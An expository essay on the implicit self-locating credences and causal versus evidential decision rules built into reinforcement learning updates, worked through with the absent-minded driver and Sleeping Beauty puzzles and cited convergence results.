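# Implicit self-locating credences and decision rules of reinforcement learning algorithms

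## What does it mean to say a learning algorithm has a credence about where it is?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The basic theory assumes that the agent can tell which situation it is in, but many agents cannot. A robot may see identical corridors on two floors of a building, and a program without memory cannot tell whether it has faced a choice before. Such an agent still has to act, and it learns from data that mix situations in which the same action has different results.

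Philosophers call this kind of ignorance self-locating uncertainty. Someone may know how the world works and still not know where or when in it they are. Philosophers measure this uncertainty with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and they disagree about what those credences should be and how to act on them. Nobody designed the standard learning algorithms around a position in this debate, but their arithmetic still weights the look-alike situations in a definite way. A small puzzle about a motorist shows this most easily.

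### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his late-night drive home on a highway. Taking the first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. Taking the second gets him home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another. Game theorists say an agent has imperfect recall when it forgets something it once knew. The driver's case is extreme because he forgets even that he has been in this situation before.

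He cannot plan to pass the first exit and leave at the second, because he could not carry out such a plan. Whatever he decides in the bar applies to any exit he meets. If he must settle on a definite action, the best he can do is to continue every time and sleep at the motel. He does better by leaving it to chance. Let p be the probability that he continues at an exit, with a fresh draw each time. He then leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p, leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p), and passes both with probability p², so his expected payoff is

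0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a fair coin at each exit already gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The slope of the payoff curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where the expected payoff is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Continuing with probability 2/3 is therefore the ex ante optimal plan, the policy with the highest expected return judged before the trip begins.

Suppose the driver has no coin to randomize with and has planned to continue, which is the best plan available to him. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that he is equally likely to be at the first or the second, so leaving now is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, twice the value of his plan. He now wants to abandon the plan, even though his preferences haven't changed and he has learned nothing, since he already knew he would reach an exit.

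Randomising does not cure this. Write b for his credence that he is at the first exit. If he picks a new p to use from here on, he expects

b(4p − 3p²) + (1 − b)(4 − 3p),

because from the second exit he gets 4 with probability 1 − p and 1 with probability p. The best new p is (7b − 3)/(6b), or 0 if that is negative. Under the optimal plan he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, which suggests b = 3/5, and the formula then gives p = 1/3. He now wants to leave with twice the probability he planned. Piccione and Rubinstein find just one policy that survives this kind of review, p = 4/9, and it earns only 32/27, about 1.19.

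The story doesn't specify the value of b or which exits the driver's choice controls. The calculation assumes that the new p applies to this exit and any later one, but not to an exit he may already have passed.

### Dividing belief among look-alike moments

The difficulty over b also underlies a better-known puzzle, Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put a volunteer to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all of this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Some answer 1/3, because over many runs only a third of the wakings would follow heads. Others answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew all along that she would wake at least once. Conitzer's lecture slides, *Sleeping Beauty and games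 of imperfect recall*, give an engineering version. Cheap roadside sensors detect wildlife but keep no record and do not communicate. A deer typically sets a sensor off twice and a bird once. If a sensor has just gone off, how likely is it that the animal is a bird?

Both answers come from counting, as the driver's case shows. Suppose he tosses a fair coin at each exit and makes the trip on 400 nights. He leaves at the first exit on about 200 nights, leaves at the second on about 100, and reaches the motel on about 100. That makes about 600 arrivals at an exit, 400 at the first and 200 at the second. If we pick one of these arrivals at random, the probability that it is at the first exit is 2/3. If we instead pick one of the 400 nights at random, and then one of that night's arrivals at random, the probability is 3/4.

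Counting arrivals gives the thirder credence. Let N(s) be the visit frequency of a state s, meaning the expected number of times the agent is in s on one run. Then

P(s | o) = N(s) / N(o),

where o is what the agent observes and N(o) adds up N over all the states that look like o. The driver reaches the first exit once per trip and the second p times, so his credence in the first exit is 1/(1 + p). Piccione and Rubinstein call beliefs of this form "consistent". Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, use the name generalised thirding and note that some authors call it the self-indication assumption.

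Counting nights gives the double-halfer credence. It leaves each complete history, or course of events from start to finish, with its ordinary probability, and splits that probability equally among the history's indistinguishable moments:

P(s | o) = Σₕ [P(h) / P(o)] × [n(s, h) / n(o, h)].

The sum runs over the histories h in which the agent observes o at least once. P(h) is the probability of the history, P(o) is the probability of observing o at least once, n(s, h) is the number of visits to s in that history, and n(o, h) is the number of times the agent observes o in it. The driver reaches one exit with probability 1 − p and two with probability p, so his credence that he is at the first exit is (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2.

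At the optimal p of 2/3, the thirder formula gives the first exit a credence of 3/5 and the double-halfer formula gives it 2/3. The two agree when p is 0 or 1, because every trip then has the same number of arrivals. The name "double-halfer" comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem. On waking, a double-halfer gives heads 1/2 and each of the two tails wakings 1/4. If she then learned that it was Monday, ordinary conditioning would raise her credence in heads to 2/3. She instead recalculates from the histories that fit what she now knows, and because each contains one Monday, she answers 1/2 again.

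Piccione and Rubinstein adopt the thirder formula because it matches long-run frequencies, and they argue that the alternative is vulnerable to a money pump. In a problem built like Sleeping Beauty, a double-halfer accepts a deal at every waking that wins $1.10 in one branch and loses $1 in the other. The losing branch has two wakings, so overall she accepts an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2. They still say they find both definitions reasonable. The argument also has a gap, because she takes the deal only if she treats each acceptance as a separate event, which is an assumption about decisions rather than credence.

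### Scoring an action

Causal decision theory (CDT) scores an action by its effects, holding fixed what the agent does at its other decision points. For an agent that observes o,

score(a) = Σₛ P(s | o) × U(s, a),

where U(s, a) is the expected payoff if the agent takes action a in state s this once and follows its usual policy everywhere else. Evidential decision theory (EDT) scores an action by what the agent should expect given that it takes that action, which includes making the same choice at every indistinguishable point. Here the thing to score is a whole way of choosing, q, which gives each action a probability:

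score(q) = Σₕ P(h | o, q) × u(h),

where u(h) is the payoff of history h and P(h | o, q) is the agent's credence in that history if it uses q wherever it observes o.

The driver plans to continue at each exit with probability p = 2/3. With thirder credence and CDT, leaving is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 1 if he is at the second exit. If he is at the first, it takes him to the second, where his policy earns 4 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 2. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, the same as leaving, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Cooper and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if, given that the agent expects to follow it, no action scores higher than the ones it uses. With double-halfer credence and EDT, each history keeps its ordinary probability because the driver is certain to meet an exit. Continuing with probability p then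 scores 4p − 3p², the same expected payoff he calculated in the bar.

CDT with double-halfer credence and EDT with thirder credence both miss the ex ante optimum, p = 2/3. Under CDT, the two actions tie when 4(1 − b) = b(4 − 3p) + (1 − b), which simplifies to b = 3/(7 − 3p). The thirder value of b gives p = 2/3, while the double-halfer value gives 1.5p² − 6.5p + 4 = 0, so p ≈ 0.743. EDT with thirder credence counts histories that reach both exits twice, which gives a score of (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). This score peaks at p = √(7/3) − 1 ≈ 0.528.

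| Credence | Decision rule | Chosen p | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | CDT | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Double-halfer | EDT | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Double-halfer | CDT | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| Thirder | EDT | 0.528 | 1.275 |

The agreement in the top two rows is not specific to these payoffs. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that an ex ante optimal plan always passes the test of CDT with thirder credence. Oesterheld and Conitzer later showed that such a plan also passes the test of EDT with double-halfer credence, a result restated in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023). However, a plan can pass either test without being optimal.

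Which rule suits the driver is still disputed. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) respond to other economists' replies to the puzzle. Aumann, Hart and Perry held that the driver controls only the exit he is at, and that controlling the other one would take magic. Gilboa went further and split the driver into two independent agents, each taking the other's behaviour as given. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that this is no less mysterious than what it replaces, because it doesn't explain why the driver should believe that his change of mind is a one-off when the same circumstances will recur. They leave the paradox unresolved, and agree with Binmore that the matter will stay unclear until theorists have "satisfactory algorithmic models of the players we study". A learning algorithm is a player of that kind, and we can inspect its arithmetic.

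### How the learning algorithms update

In reinforcement learning the environment is at each step in some state, here the first exit or the second. The agent receives an observation o, takes an action a and gets a reward r, which is a number. One run from start to finish is an episode. The return from a given step, G, is the sum of the rewards from there on,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. For the driver γ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end, so the return is just the payoff of the trip. His two states give the same observation, "exit", which makes them aliased states. His policy is memoryless: it gives the probability π(a | o) of each action from the current observation alone, and the single number p describes all of it.

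Many algorithms keep a table of action values. When the agent can see the state s, the value Q(s, a) is the expected sum of discounted rewards from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards, the definition used in *Bridging the Gap between Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Representation* (2010). An agent that sees only an observation o uses Q(o, a) instead. The driver's table has two entries, one for leaving and one for continuing, and each applies to both exits.

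Monte Carlo evaluation waits until the episode is over. It then goes back through the steps and moves each entry toward the return that followed:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [G − Q(o, a)].

The step size α is a small positive number that sets how far the entry moves. Over many episodes the entry becomes a running average of returns.

SARSA does not wait for the end. It takes the reward r that has just arrived and fills in the rest of the return with the learner's own estimate for the next observation o′ and the next action a′:

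Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [r + γQ(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)].

Bootstrapping means using the learner's own estimate in place of the return that actually follows. When the episode ends, there is no next observation, so the estimate is set to zero.

Q-learning bootstraps too, but from the highest-valued next action, whether or not the agent goes on to take it:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)],

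with the maximum over all next actions a′. *Optimal Decision-Making in Mixed-Agent Partially Observable Stochastic Environments via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts the contrast this way: that thesis on mixed-agent environments has SARSA learning the values of the policy the agent is executing, and Q-learning those of the greedy policy, which always takes the highest-valued action. Q-learning can therefore learn about one policy while a different one, the behaviour policy, generates the data.

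REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, needs no table of values. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and after an episode the algorithm changes them once for each step:

θ ← θ + αG ∇ log π(a | o).

The gradient ∇ log π(a | o) points in the direction in which a small change in θ most increases the log-probability of action a given observation o. Actions that came before a high return become more probable. For the driver, θ could be a single number that sets p.

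These rules make different updates after a trip on which the driver continues, then leaves, and gets home with a payoff of 4. Monte Carlo evaluation moves both entries toward 4. SARSA moves the entry for leaving toward 4, but it moves the entry for continuing toward the current entry for leaving, which also reflects the zero payoffs from nights when he left too soon. Q-learning moves the entry for continuing toward the larger of the two entries, which may be the entry for continuing itself. REINFORCE pushes p up for the first decision and down for the second, each in proportion to the payoff of 4.

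### The weights inside an average

Under Monte Carlo evaluation, the algorithm stores one value for leaving, although leaving yields 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second. This value settles near 4 times the share of its updates that come from the second exit, so that share acts as a credence in being there. If the share is 40 per cent, the value settles at 1.6, which is also what the CDT formula gives for a driver who is 60 per cent sure of being at the first exit.

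More generally, let T(s, a) be the average target toward which a rule moves an entry when the agent has in fact taken a in state s. In the SARSA rule, for instance, the target is r + γQ(o′, a′). Once the expected update is zero, an averaging rule satisfies

Q(o, a) = Σₛ w(s) × T(s, a),

where the sum runs over the aliased states behind o and the weights w(s) are never negative and add up to 1. These weights are the rule's implicit credence. The equation has the shape of the CDT score, with w in place of P and T in place of U. That does not yet make the rule a causal one, since everything depends on what goes into T. REINFORCE keeps no such average, and a separate identity, about the slope of the expected return, shows what its updates add up to.

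The weights a learner gives to the two exits depend on its learning rule, even when the nights and the driver are the same. In the example of 400 nights of coin-tossing, suppose a learner keeps one running average of the payoff from "exit". If it adds a figure for every arrival, 400 of its 600 figures come from the first exit, which is the thirder's 2/3. The general proof comes with the discussion of visit averages. If it instead adds a figure for one randomly chosen arrival per night, about 300 of its 400 figures come from the first exit, which is the double-halfer's 3/4.

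A learning algorithm can have an implicit credence about where it is without believing anything. The driver's table holds a value for leaving and a value for continuing, neither of which is a probability of being anywhere, and nothing in the program could be used to work out which exit this is. Similarly, a college gets a larger average class size when it averages over students instead of classes, because a big class counts once for every student in it, but this doesn't mean the college has an opinion about which class a given student is sitting in. An implicit credence is likewise a fact about how an average is weighted. Finding out whether a large trained network also comes to represent its own location would take evidence from inside the network.

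We can't reliably infer a trained agent's beliefs from its choices alone, as economists try to do with people, without also looking at the arithmetic, because agents with different beliefs can make the same choice. In an example from Conitzer, Sleeping Beauty is offered a bet at each waking that pays her 11 if the coin landed heads and costs her 10 if it landed tails. A thirder who follows CDT works out 1/3 × 11 − 2/3 × 10 = −3 and declines. A halfer who follows EDT expects to accept on both days if she accepts now, so she works out 1/2 × 11 − 1/2 × 20 = −4.5 and also declines. A thirder who follows EDT declines too, at about −9.7. Only a halfer who follows CDT accepts, expecting to gain 0.5, so a refusal rules out just one of the four pairings. The halfer who follows CDT can also be led into a certain loss with a further bet on Sunday that costs her 12 on heads and pays 13 on tails. She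 would accept that bet whichever pairing she used, but combined with the bets she accepts on waking, it leaves her down 1 on heads and down 7 on tails.

The driver's behavior doesn't reveal his credences either. If he continues two-thirds of the time, he may give 3 to 2 odds that he is at the first exit rather than the second and judge each choice by its own effects. Or he may give 2 to 1 odds and treat his choice as determining what he does at both exits. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) makes the related point that the decision theory a reinforcement learner acquires depends on how it updates.

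The difference matters because the pairings lead to different choices in other problems. In the main example of Tewolde and colleagues, an agent receives a payoff of 5 only if it takes one particular action on its first visit to a situation and a different one on its second, but it cannot tell the visits apart. Suppose it always takes a third action, which earns nothing. By the standard of CDT with thirder credence, it has no reason to change, because changing its action on only one visit would not earn the 5. By the standard of EDT with double-halfer credence, it should switch to choosing between the two useful actions with equal probability, which produces the right sequence a quarter of the time and earns 5/4 on average.

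## Which credence is built into values averaged over visits?

A learner that makes one update per visit, and counts every update equally, ends up with the thirder credence. The proof needs only the arithmetic of averages. Suppose the learner keeps a single number V for an observation o, and let Gₖ be the target of its k-th update, such as the return that followed the k-th visit. With a step size of 1/k, the rule is

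Vₖ = Vₖ₋₁ + (1/k)(Gₖ − Vₖ₋₁) = [(k − 1)Vₖ₋₁ + Gₖ] / k,

so V is always the plain mean of the targets so far. The learner cannot sort these targets by state, but we can. If K(s) of the K(o) visits took place in state s, then

V = Σₛ [K(s) / K(o)] × (mean target over the visits to s).

As the number of episodes grows, K(s) and K(o), each divided by that number, approach the visit frequencies N(s) and N(o). The weights therefore approach N(s)/N(o), which is the thirder formula.

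Suppose the driver makes 900 trips and continues with probability 2/3. He reaches the first exit 900 times and the second about 600 times, so their weights are 900/1500 = 0.6 and 600/1500 = 0.4. He earns 4/3 on average from the first exit onward and 2 from the second. His estimate of the value of being at an exit therefore settles at 0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.6. This is more than the 4/3 his plan earns per trip, because only trips that get past the first exit earn anything, and the average counts each of those trips twice.

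The weights stay the same when the learner keeps a separate entry for each action. Of the 900 trips, about 300 end at the first exit and 200 at the second. He continues about 600 times at the first exit and 400 times at the second, so the ratio is 3 to 2 for both actions. He chooses without knowing which exit he is at, so his choice is no evidence of which one it is.

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a learner that averages a 1 for each waking after heads and a 0 for each waking after tails settles at the thirder's 1/3. If the experimenters woke her 999 times on tails instead of twice, the average would be 1/1000, although the coin would still be fair.

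The step size 1/k makes the proof easy, but it isn't essential. With a small constant step size α, the entry for action a stops drifting when its expected update over an episode is zero:

Σₛ N(s) π(a | o) α [T(s, a) − Q(o, a)] = 0,

where T(s, a) is the average target, as before. The factors π(a | o) and α are the same for every aliased state, so they cancel and leave Q(o, a) = Σₛ [N(s)/N(o)] T(s, a). A neural network in place of the table faces the same constraint. If both exits produce the same input, the network gives the same output for both, and the output that minimises squared error summed over visits is the visit-weighted mean.

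### Occupancy as a definition of value

Researchers in reinforcement learning arrived at these weights without any interest in Sleeping Beauty. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, asked what value an observation could have when several hidden states produce it. A state keeps its ordinary value V(s) whether or not the agent can see it, so they defined the value of an observation as a weighted average,

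V(o) = Σₛ P(s | o) V(s), with P(s | o) = P(o | s) P(s) / P(o).

P(s) is the long-run share of time steps that the environment spends in s under the policy. P(s | o), called the asymptotic occupancy probability, follows from Bayes' rule with P(s) as the prior. When a given state always produces the same observation, as each exit does, P(s | o) is the share of visits to o that take place in s. If the driver repeats his trip every night, the first exit again accounts for 1/(1 + p) of his arrivals at exits in the long run, so counting by time step and counting by trip give the same credence.

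One reason to choose this average is that it adds up correctly when each observation's value is weighted by how often the observation occurs. Summing P(o) × P(s | o) over observations gives back P(s), and Singh and colleagues show that the weighted values total the average payoff per step divided by 1 − γ. A companion paper, Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan's *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, gives a Monte Carlo method for computing such values. The method starts a new sample of returns at every occurrence of an observation and averages the samples. To get action values, it groups the samples by the action taken.

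Later convergence proofs give the same weights for Q-learning, including for agents with some memory. In *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024), the agent acts on an "agent state", a summary that it updates with each new observation. The summary might be the last few camera frames or the internal state of a recurrent neural network. If the agent explores with a fixed policy and tries every action in every agent state infinitely often, Q-learning converges to the solution of a simplified problem, which merges the hidden states behind each agent state into one by averaging over them with occupancy weights. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) extends the result to versions of Q-learning that add a bonus for keeping the policy random, and notes that the weights do not depend on the action, for the reason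 we saw with the driver.

*Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (Kara and Yüksel, 2023) assumes even less structure. It uses step sizes that shrink with the number of visits, as in the derivation above, and assumes only that long-run averages converge, so the environment could contain other learners or hidden variables of any kind. The limit depends on ratios of those averages, such as the total cost incurred on visits to an entry divided by the number of visits.

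These theorems cover lookup tables. Less is proved about large networks, which share parameters between observations. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) studies values that are weighted sums of fixed features. When evaluating a fixed policy, the estimates converge to a limit that again depends on the long-run distribution of the data. Q-learning with such features can fail to converge, except in special cases, such as when the features sort situations into bins. For a deep network whose policy changes as it learns, the visit average is therefore a good guide to what each update does, but none of these theorems guarantees that the values converge to it.

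### The policy that produced the data

The visit frequencies in the formula depend on the policy that generated the visits. This hardly matters in a fully visible environment, where Q-learning finds the same values under any exploration policy that keeps trying every action in every state. That is one of Q-learning's main advantages. Singh and colleagues point out that no algorithm can keep it once states are hidden, because the policy followed during learning changes the occupancy probabilities, which are part of how the values are defined.

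Suppose the driver explores by tossing a fair coin at each exit. As in the example of the 400 nights, a third of his arrivals are at the second exit, so his learned value for leaving settles at 1/3 × 4 = 4/3. Now suppose the greedy policy, which he will use once training ends, is to leave at every exit. Under that policy he never reaches the second exit and earns 0. The learned value still includes a one-third credence in being at the second exit, because a third of his arrivals during exploration were there.

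In general, a behaviour policy that continues with probability p gives the second exit a weight of p/(1 + p). By varying how the driver explores, we can move this credence anywhere between 0 and 1/2, and the value of leaving anywhere between 0 and 2, without changing the road, the payoffs or the learning rule. An off-policy learner evaluates one policy on data from another. The philosophical version of the problem usually excludes this mismatch. In the equilibrium concepts that Tewolde and colleagues analyse, the player assumes that she has followed the strategy under test up to the present decision.

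A replay buffer mixes the data further. It stores past steps, and the learner draws from them at random for its updates, so it can use each step more than once. The buffer usually holds steps from many earlier versions of the policy. The learner's implicit credence in each state is then the share of stored steps that came from that state. When the steps come from several policies, this share can differ from one action to another.

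If a buffer holds 1,000 trips from a driver who tossed a coin at each exit and 1,000 from a later driver who always continued, the entries for leaving and continuing weight the exits differently. Only the first driver ever left, 500 times at the first exit and 250 times at the second, so the entry for leaving gives the second exit a weight of 1/3. The entry for continuing draws on both drivers, with 1,500 steps from the first exit and 1,250 from the second, so it gives the second exit a weight of 5/11, or about 0.45. Although the learner counts every step equally, it in effect compares leaving under one credence with continuing under another, and no single belief about location matches both entries.

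The step size also affects which policy the credence reflects. With a step size of 1/k, the oldest visit counts as much as the newest, so the credence reflects the average of all the policies the learner has used. With a constant step size of 0.1, the latest seven visits to an entry carry just over half the weight, so the credence follows the current policy more closely, but the values are noisier.

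A training program can correct the mismatch because its log records the order of the steps, which the driver cannot see. To evaluate a policy that continues with probability p on data from the coin-tosser, the program multiplies every update from the second exit by p/(1/2), the ratio of the two policies' chances of reaching that exit. For p = 2/3 the factor is 4/3, which restores the weights of 0.6 and 0.4. For a policy that always leaves, the factor is 0, so the second exit gets no weight. Ordinary Q-learning does not make this correction.

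Memory is another way to reduce the problem. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, study a learner that acts on a window of recent observations and actions. Its implicit credence about the hidden state starts from the long-run occupancy under the exploration policy and is updated by Bayes' rule on the contents of the window. If the recent evidence is informative enough, or the influence of past states fades quickly, the starting point matters less as the window gets longer. The resulting loss shrinks exponentially with the length of the window under suitable conditions, but the number of samples the learner needs grows exponentially too. For the driver, a window that also held the previous observation would be enough, provided the bar doesn't look like an exit.

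### Other ways of counting

The usual conditions for convergence don't require a programmer to count every visit once, as an example in Kara and Yüksel's 2021 paper shows. A hidden state alternates between −1 and +1, so the environment spends half its time in each. If the step size is zero at every even-numbered step, all the updates come from one of the two states, and the starting state determines which. The learner still converges, but to values that give that state a weight of 1. Kara and Yüksel rule this out by choosing step sizes that average over time.

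More natural alternatives correspond to rival answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Train a predictor to report a probability q that the coin landed heads, and penalise it with log loss, which is −log q if the coin landed heads and −log(1 − q) if it landed tails. If the predictor incurs this loss at every awakening, its expected loss per experiment is

−½ log q − ½ × 2 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 1/3. If the programmer first averages the losses within each experiment, the factor of 2 disappears and the minimum moves to q = 1/2. The predictor, the coin and the data are the same in both cases.

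Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, found the same split using squared error instead of log loss. Summing the errors over all awakenings gives Beauty an expected error of 1/3 if she answers 1/3 and 3/8 if she answers 1/2. Averaging the errors over the awakenings in each outcome gives 5/18 and 1/4, so answering 1/2 does better. *Sleeping Beauty: an accuracy based approach* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the result to every strictly proper scoring rule, that is, any rule under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting exactly what she believes.

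Kierland and Monton consider it permissible for Beauty to minimise either her total error or her average error, and they find no conclusive argument for either goal. If she wants all of her opinions to be accurate, she should add up the errors. If she cares only about her present opinion and doesn't know which awakening this is, she can take the average as her best estimate of its error. The choice is easier for a programmer, who can base it on how the predictor will be used. The sum is the right thing to minimise if someone will rely on the predictor's report at every awakening, because each error then does separate damage. The average is the right choice if someone will consult one report per experiment.

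Programmers can also make this choice without noticing. Training code often processes several episodes as a batch and divides the total loss by the number of steps in the batch. The Alignment Forum post calculates the best answer when we average over all the awakenings in n experiments. With n = 1 it is 1/2. With n = 2 it is 5/12, because both coins land heads a quarter of the time, and then every awakening follows heads. Half the time only one coin lands heads, and then a third of the awakenings follow heads. As n grows, the answer falls toward 1/3, and by n = 32 it is about 0.338. A predictor trained this way would therefore report a probability of heads that depends on the batch size. Developers face a similar choice in language-model training, where they must decide whether to divide by the length of a response.

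Another common choice is first-visit Monte Carlo, which uses only the first occurrence of an observation in each episode and ignores the rest. In a fully visible environment, first-visit and every-visit averages converge to the same values, so the choice affects only how quickly and smoothly the learner gets there. With aliased states it changes the answer. For a learner that keeps one average per observation, the three ways of counting give these weights:

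| What the learner counts | Beauty: heads Monday, tails Monday, tails Tuesday | Driver at p = 2/3: first exit, second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Every visit equally | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3/5, 2/5 |
| Every episode equally, split among its visits | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Only the first visit in each episode | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 0 |

Counting episodes equally and counting only first visits both make Beauty report 1/2 for heads, but they differ about which day it is. The learner that counts episodes equally splits each episode's weight among its visits, which gives Tuesday a weight of 1/4, while the first-visit learner behaves as if it were always Monday.

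The middle row is the double-halfer credence, but a table of action values doesn't reproduce it. If each update from the 900 trips is divided by the number of exits reached on that trip, the 300 trips that end at the first exit count in full toward the entry for leaving. The 200 that end at the second count half each, because they involved two decisions. The entry for leaving therefore gives the first exit a weight of 300/400 = 3/4. For continuing, all the trips involved reach both exits, so the halves cancel and the weight is 600/1000 = 3/5. Neither weight is the double-halfer's 2/3. The number of exits the driver reaches depends on what he does, so his own action is evidence about where he is under this way of counting, though not under the thirder's.

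With first-visit counting, the driver updates only at the first exit of each trip. His entry for leaving settles at 0, because leaving there always pays 0. Continuing from the first exit pays 4 − 3p on average, which is at least 1 whatever p is. He therefore learns to continue every time and earns 1 per trip, less than the 4/3 average of the optimal plan.

Some versions of the method use the first occurrence of each pair of observation and action, instead of the first occurrence of the observation. The driver can leave only once per trip, so every departure then counts, and at p = 2/3 the entry for leaving has the thirder's weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The entry for continuing still draws only on the first exit, because a driver who continues at the second has already continued at the first.

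## Do learned action values follow causal or evidential decision theory?

Learned action values can follow either theory, depending on how the agent explores. The credence implicit in an average concerns only where the agent is, but a decision rule also needs an assumption about what the agent does at its other decision points. A learner's data supply that assumption. If the driver chooses randomly and independently at each exit, his record shows the effect of a single choice, as in causal decision theory. If he picks one action before each trip and takes it at every exit, his record shows what happens when he chooses the same way at both exits, as in evidential decision theory. The difference is easiest to see in Monte Carlo evaluation, which averages only observed returns, not estimates.

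### A fresh draw at every exit

Suppose the driver continues with probability p, with a fresh draw each time, and the learner counts every visit equally. The exits then have the thirder's weights of 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p). Leaving pays only at the second exit, so its entry settles at

Q(leave) = 4p / (1 + p).

Continuing pays 1 at the second exit and an average of 4 − 3p at the first, so its entry settles at

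Q(continue) = [(4 − 3p) + p × 1] / (1 + p) = (4 − 2p) / (1 + p).

The two values are equal when 4p = 4 − 2p, so p = 2/3, where both are 1.6. Continuing has the higher value when p is below 2/3, and leaving has the higher value when p is above it. A learner that gradually shifts probability toward the better action therefore converges to p = 2/3, which is the ex ante optimal plan.

These are the scores that CDT gives with thirder credence. That may seem odd, because the entry for leaving is only the average return on the occasions when the driver left. It is a conditional expectation, the kind of quantity that EDT uses. The two agree here because his draw depends on nothing except the observation. By Bayes' rule,

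P(s | o, a) = P(s | o) × π(a | o) / π(a | o) = P(s | o),

so his action carries no news about which exit he is at. It carries no news about his choice at the other exit either, since that comes from a separate draw. The occasions when he left differ systematically from the occasions when he continued only in what followed from the choice.

The resulting score need not be the payoff of any plan the driver could carry out. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) illustrates this with a driver who plans to leave at every exit, so he can only be at the first one. CDT evaluates continuing as passing that exit and then leaving at the second as planned, which gets him home. The learned values match this evaluation, since continuing is worth nearly 4 and leaving nearly 0 when p is close to 0. But he cannot carry out a plan to continue once and then leave, as he already knew in the bar.

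These scores nevertheless lead to the best plan because they give the right answer for small changes in p. The gap between the two values is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). Multiplying it by the average number of exits he reaches per trip, 1 + p, gives 4 − 6p, the slope of his expected payoff. Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that the slope of the expected payoff with respect to an action's probability equals the visit frequency times the action's score under CDT with thirder credence. If the driver raises p slightly, he changes his choice at the first exit on a few trips and at the second on a few others, but he almost never changes both on the same trip. At p = 0.50 the slope is 1, so raising p to 0.51 should gain about 0.01, and the actual gain is 0.0097.

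Jaakkola and colleagues had used the same fact in 1994 to show that a learner can improve a memoryless policy step by step. Moving the policy a small fraction ε of the way toward actions with higher values raises the average reward in proportion to ε, with an error of order ε². The process stops when no action has a higher value than the policy's own average, and the resulting policy may not be the best one.

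Programs given the whole problem can calculate these one-time deviations directly. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, did so on 61 problem instances, including some about testing AI agents in simulation. Finding the optimal plan is NP-hard, and a commercial solver that guarantees the optimum failed on all but tiny instances. They looked instead for policies that no one-time deviation improves. The fastest method was regret matching, which keeps a running total of how much better each action would have scored than the current policy, then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. It was usually orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent, and the policies it found were at least as good.

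### When learning from experience is causal

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, give a general argument that covers the driver with fresh draws. A reward cannot cause an earlier action, so if the two are correlated, either the action affects the reward or something else affects both. An agent that learns online, from its own interaction with the environment, chooses actions based on its observations, which the learner also has. Once the learner takes these observations into account, no hidden factor remains that could have influenced both the action and the reward. The average reward after an action is then the same as if someone had intervened to make the agent take it. Schulte and Poupart prove this for rewards, next states and action values, provided the learner observes every cause of the agent's actions.

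Their main exception is learning from someone else's records. In one of their examples, a hockey player shoots only when he is healthy and close to the goal, and he scores if the goalie is unhealthy. The player and the goalie are each healthy half the time. In the records, half of the shots go in. A coach who cannot see the player's health might expect the same success rate from ordering a shot whenever the player is close to the goal. The true rate is a quarter, because the player would be unhealthy half the time and would then miss. A player who learns from his own shots doesn't make this mistake, because he knows whether he is healthy.

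Random exploration does not violate the condition, because an agent that occasionally tries a random action still bases its behaviour on the same observations. The driver's uncertainty about which exit he is at does not violate it either, as long as p stays fixed and each draw is independent, because the exit then affects his payoff but not his choice.

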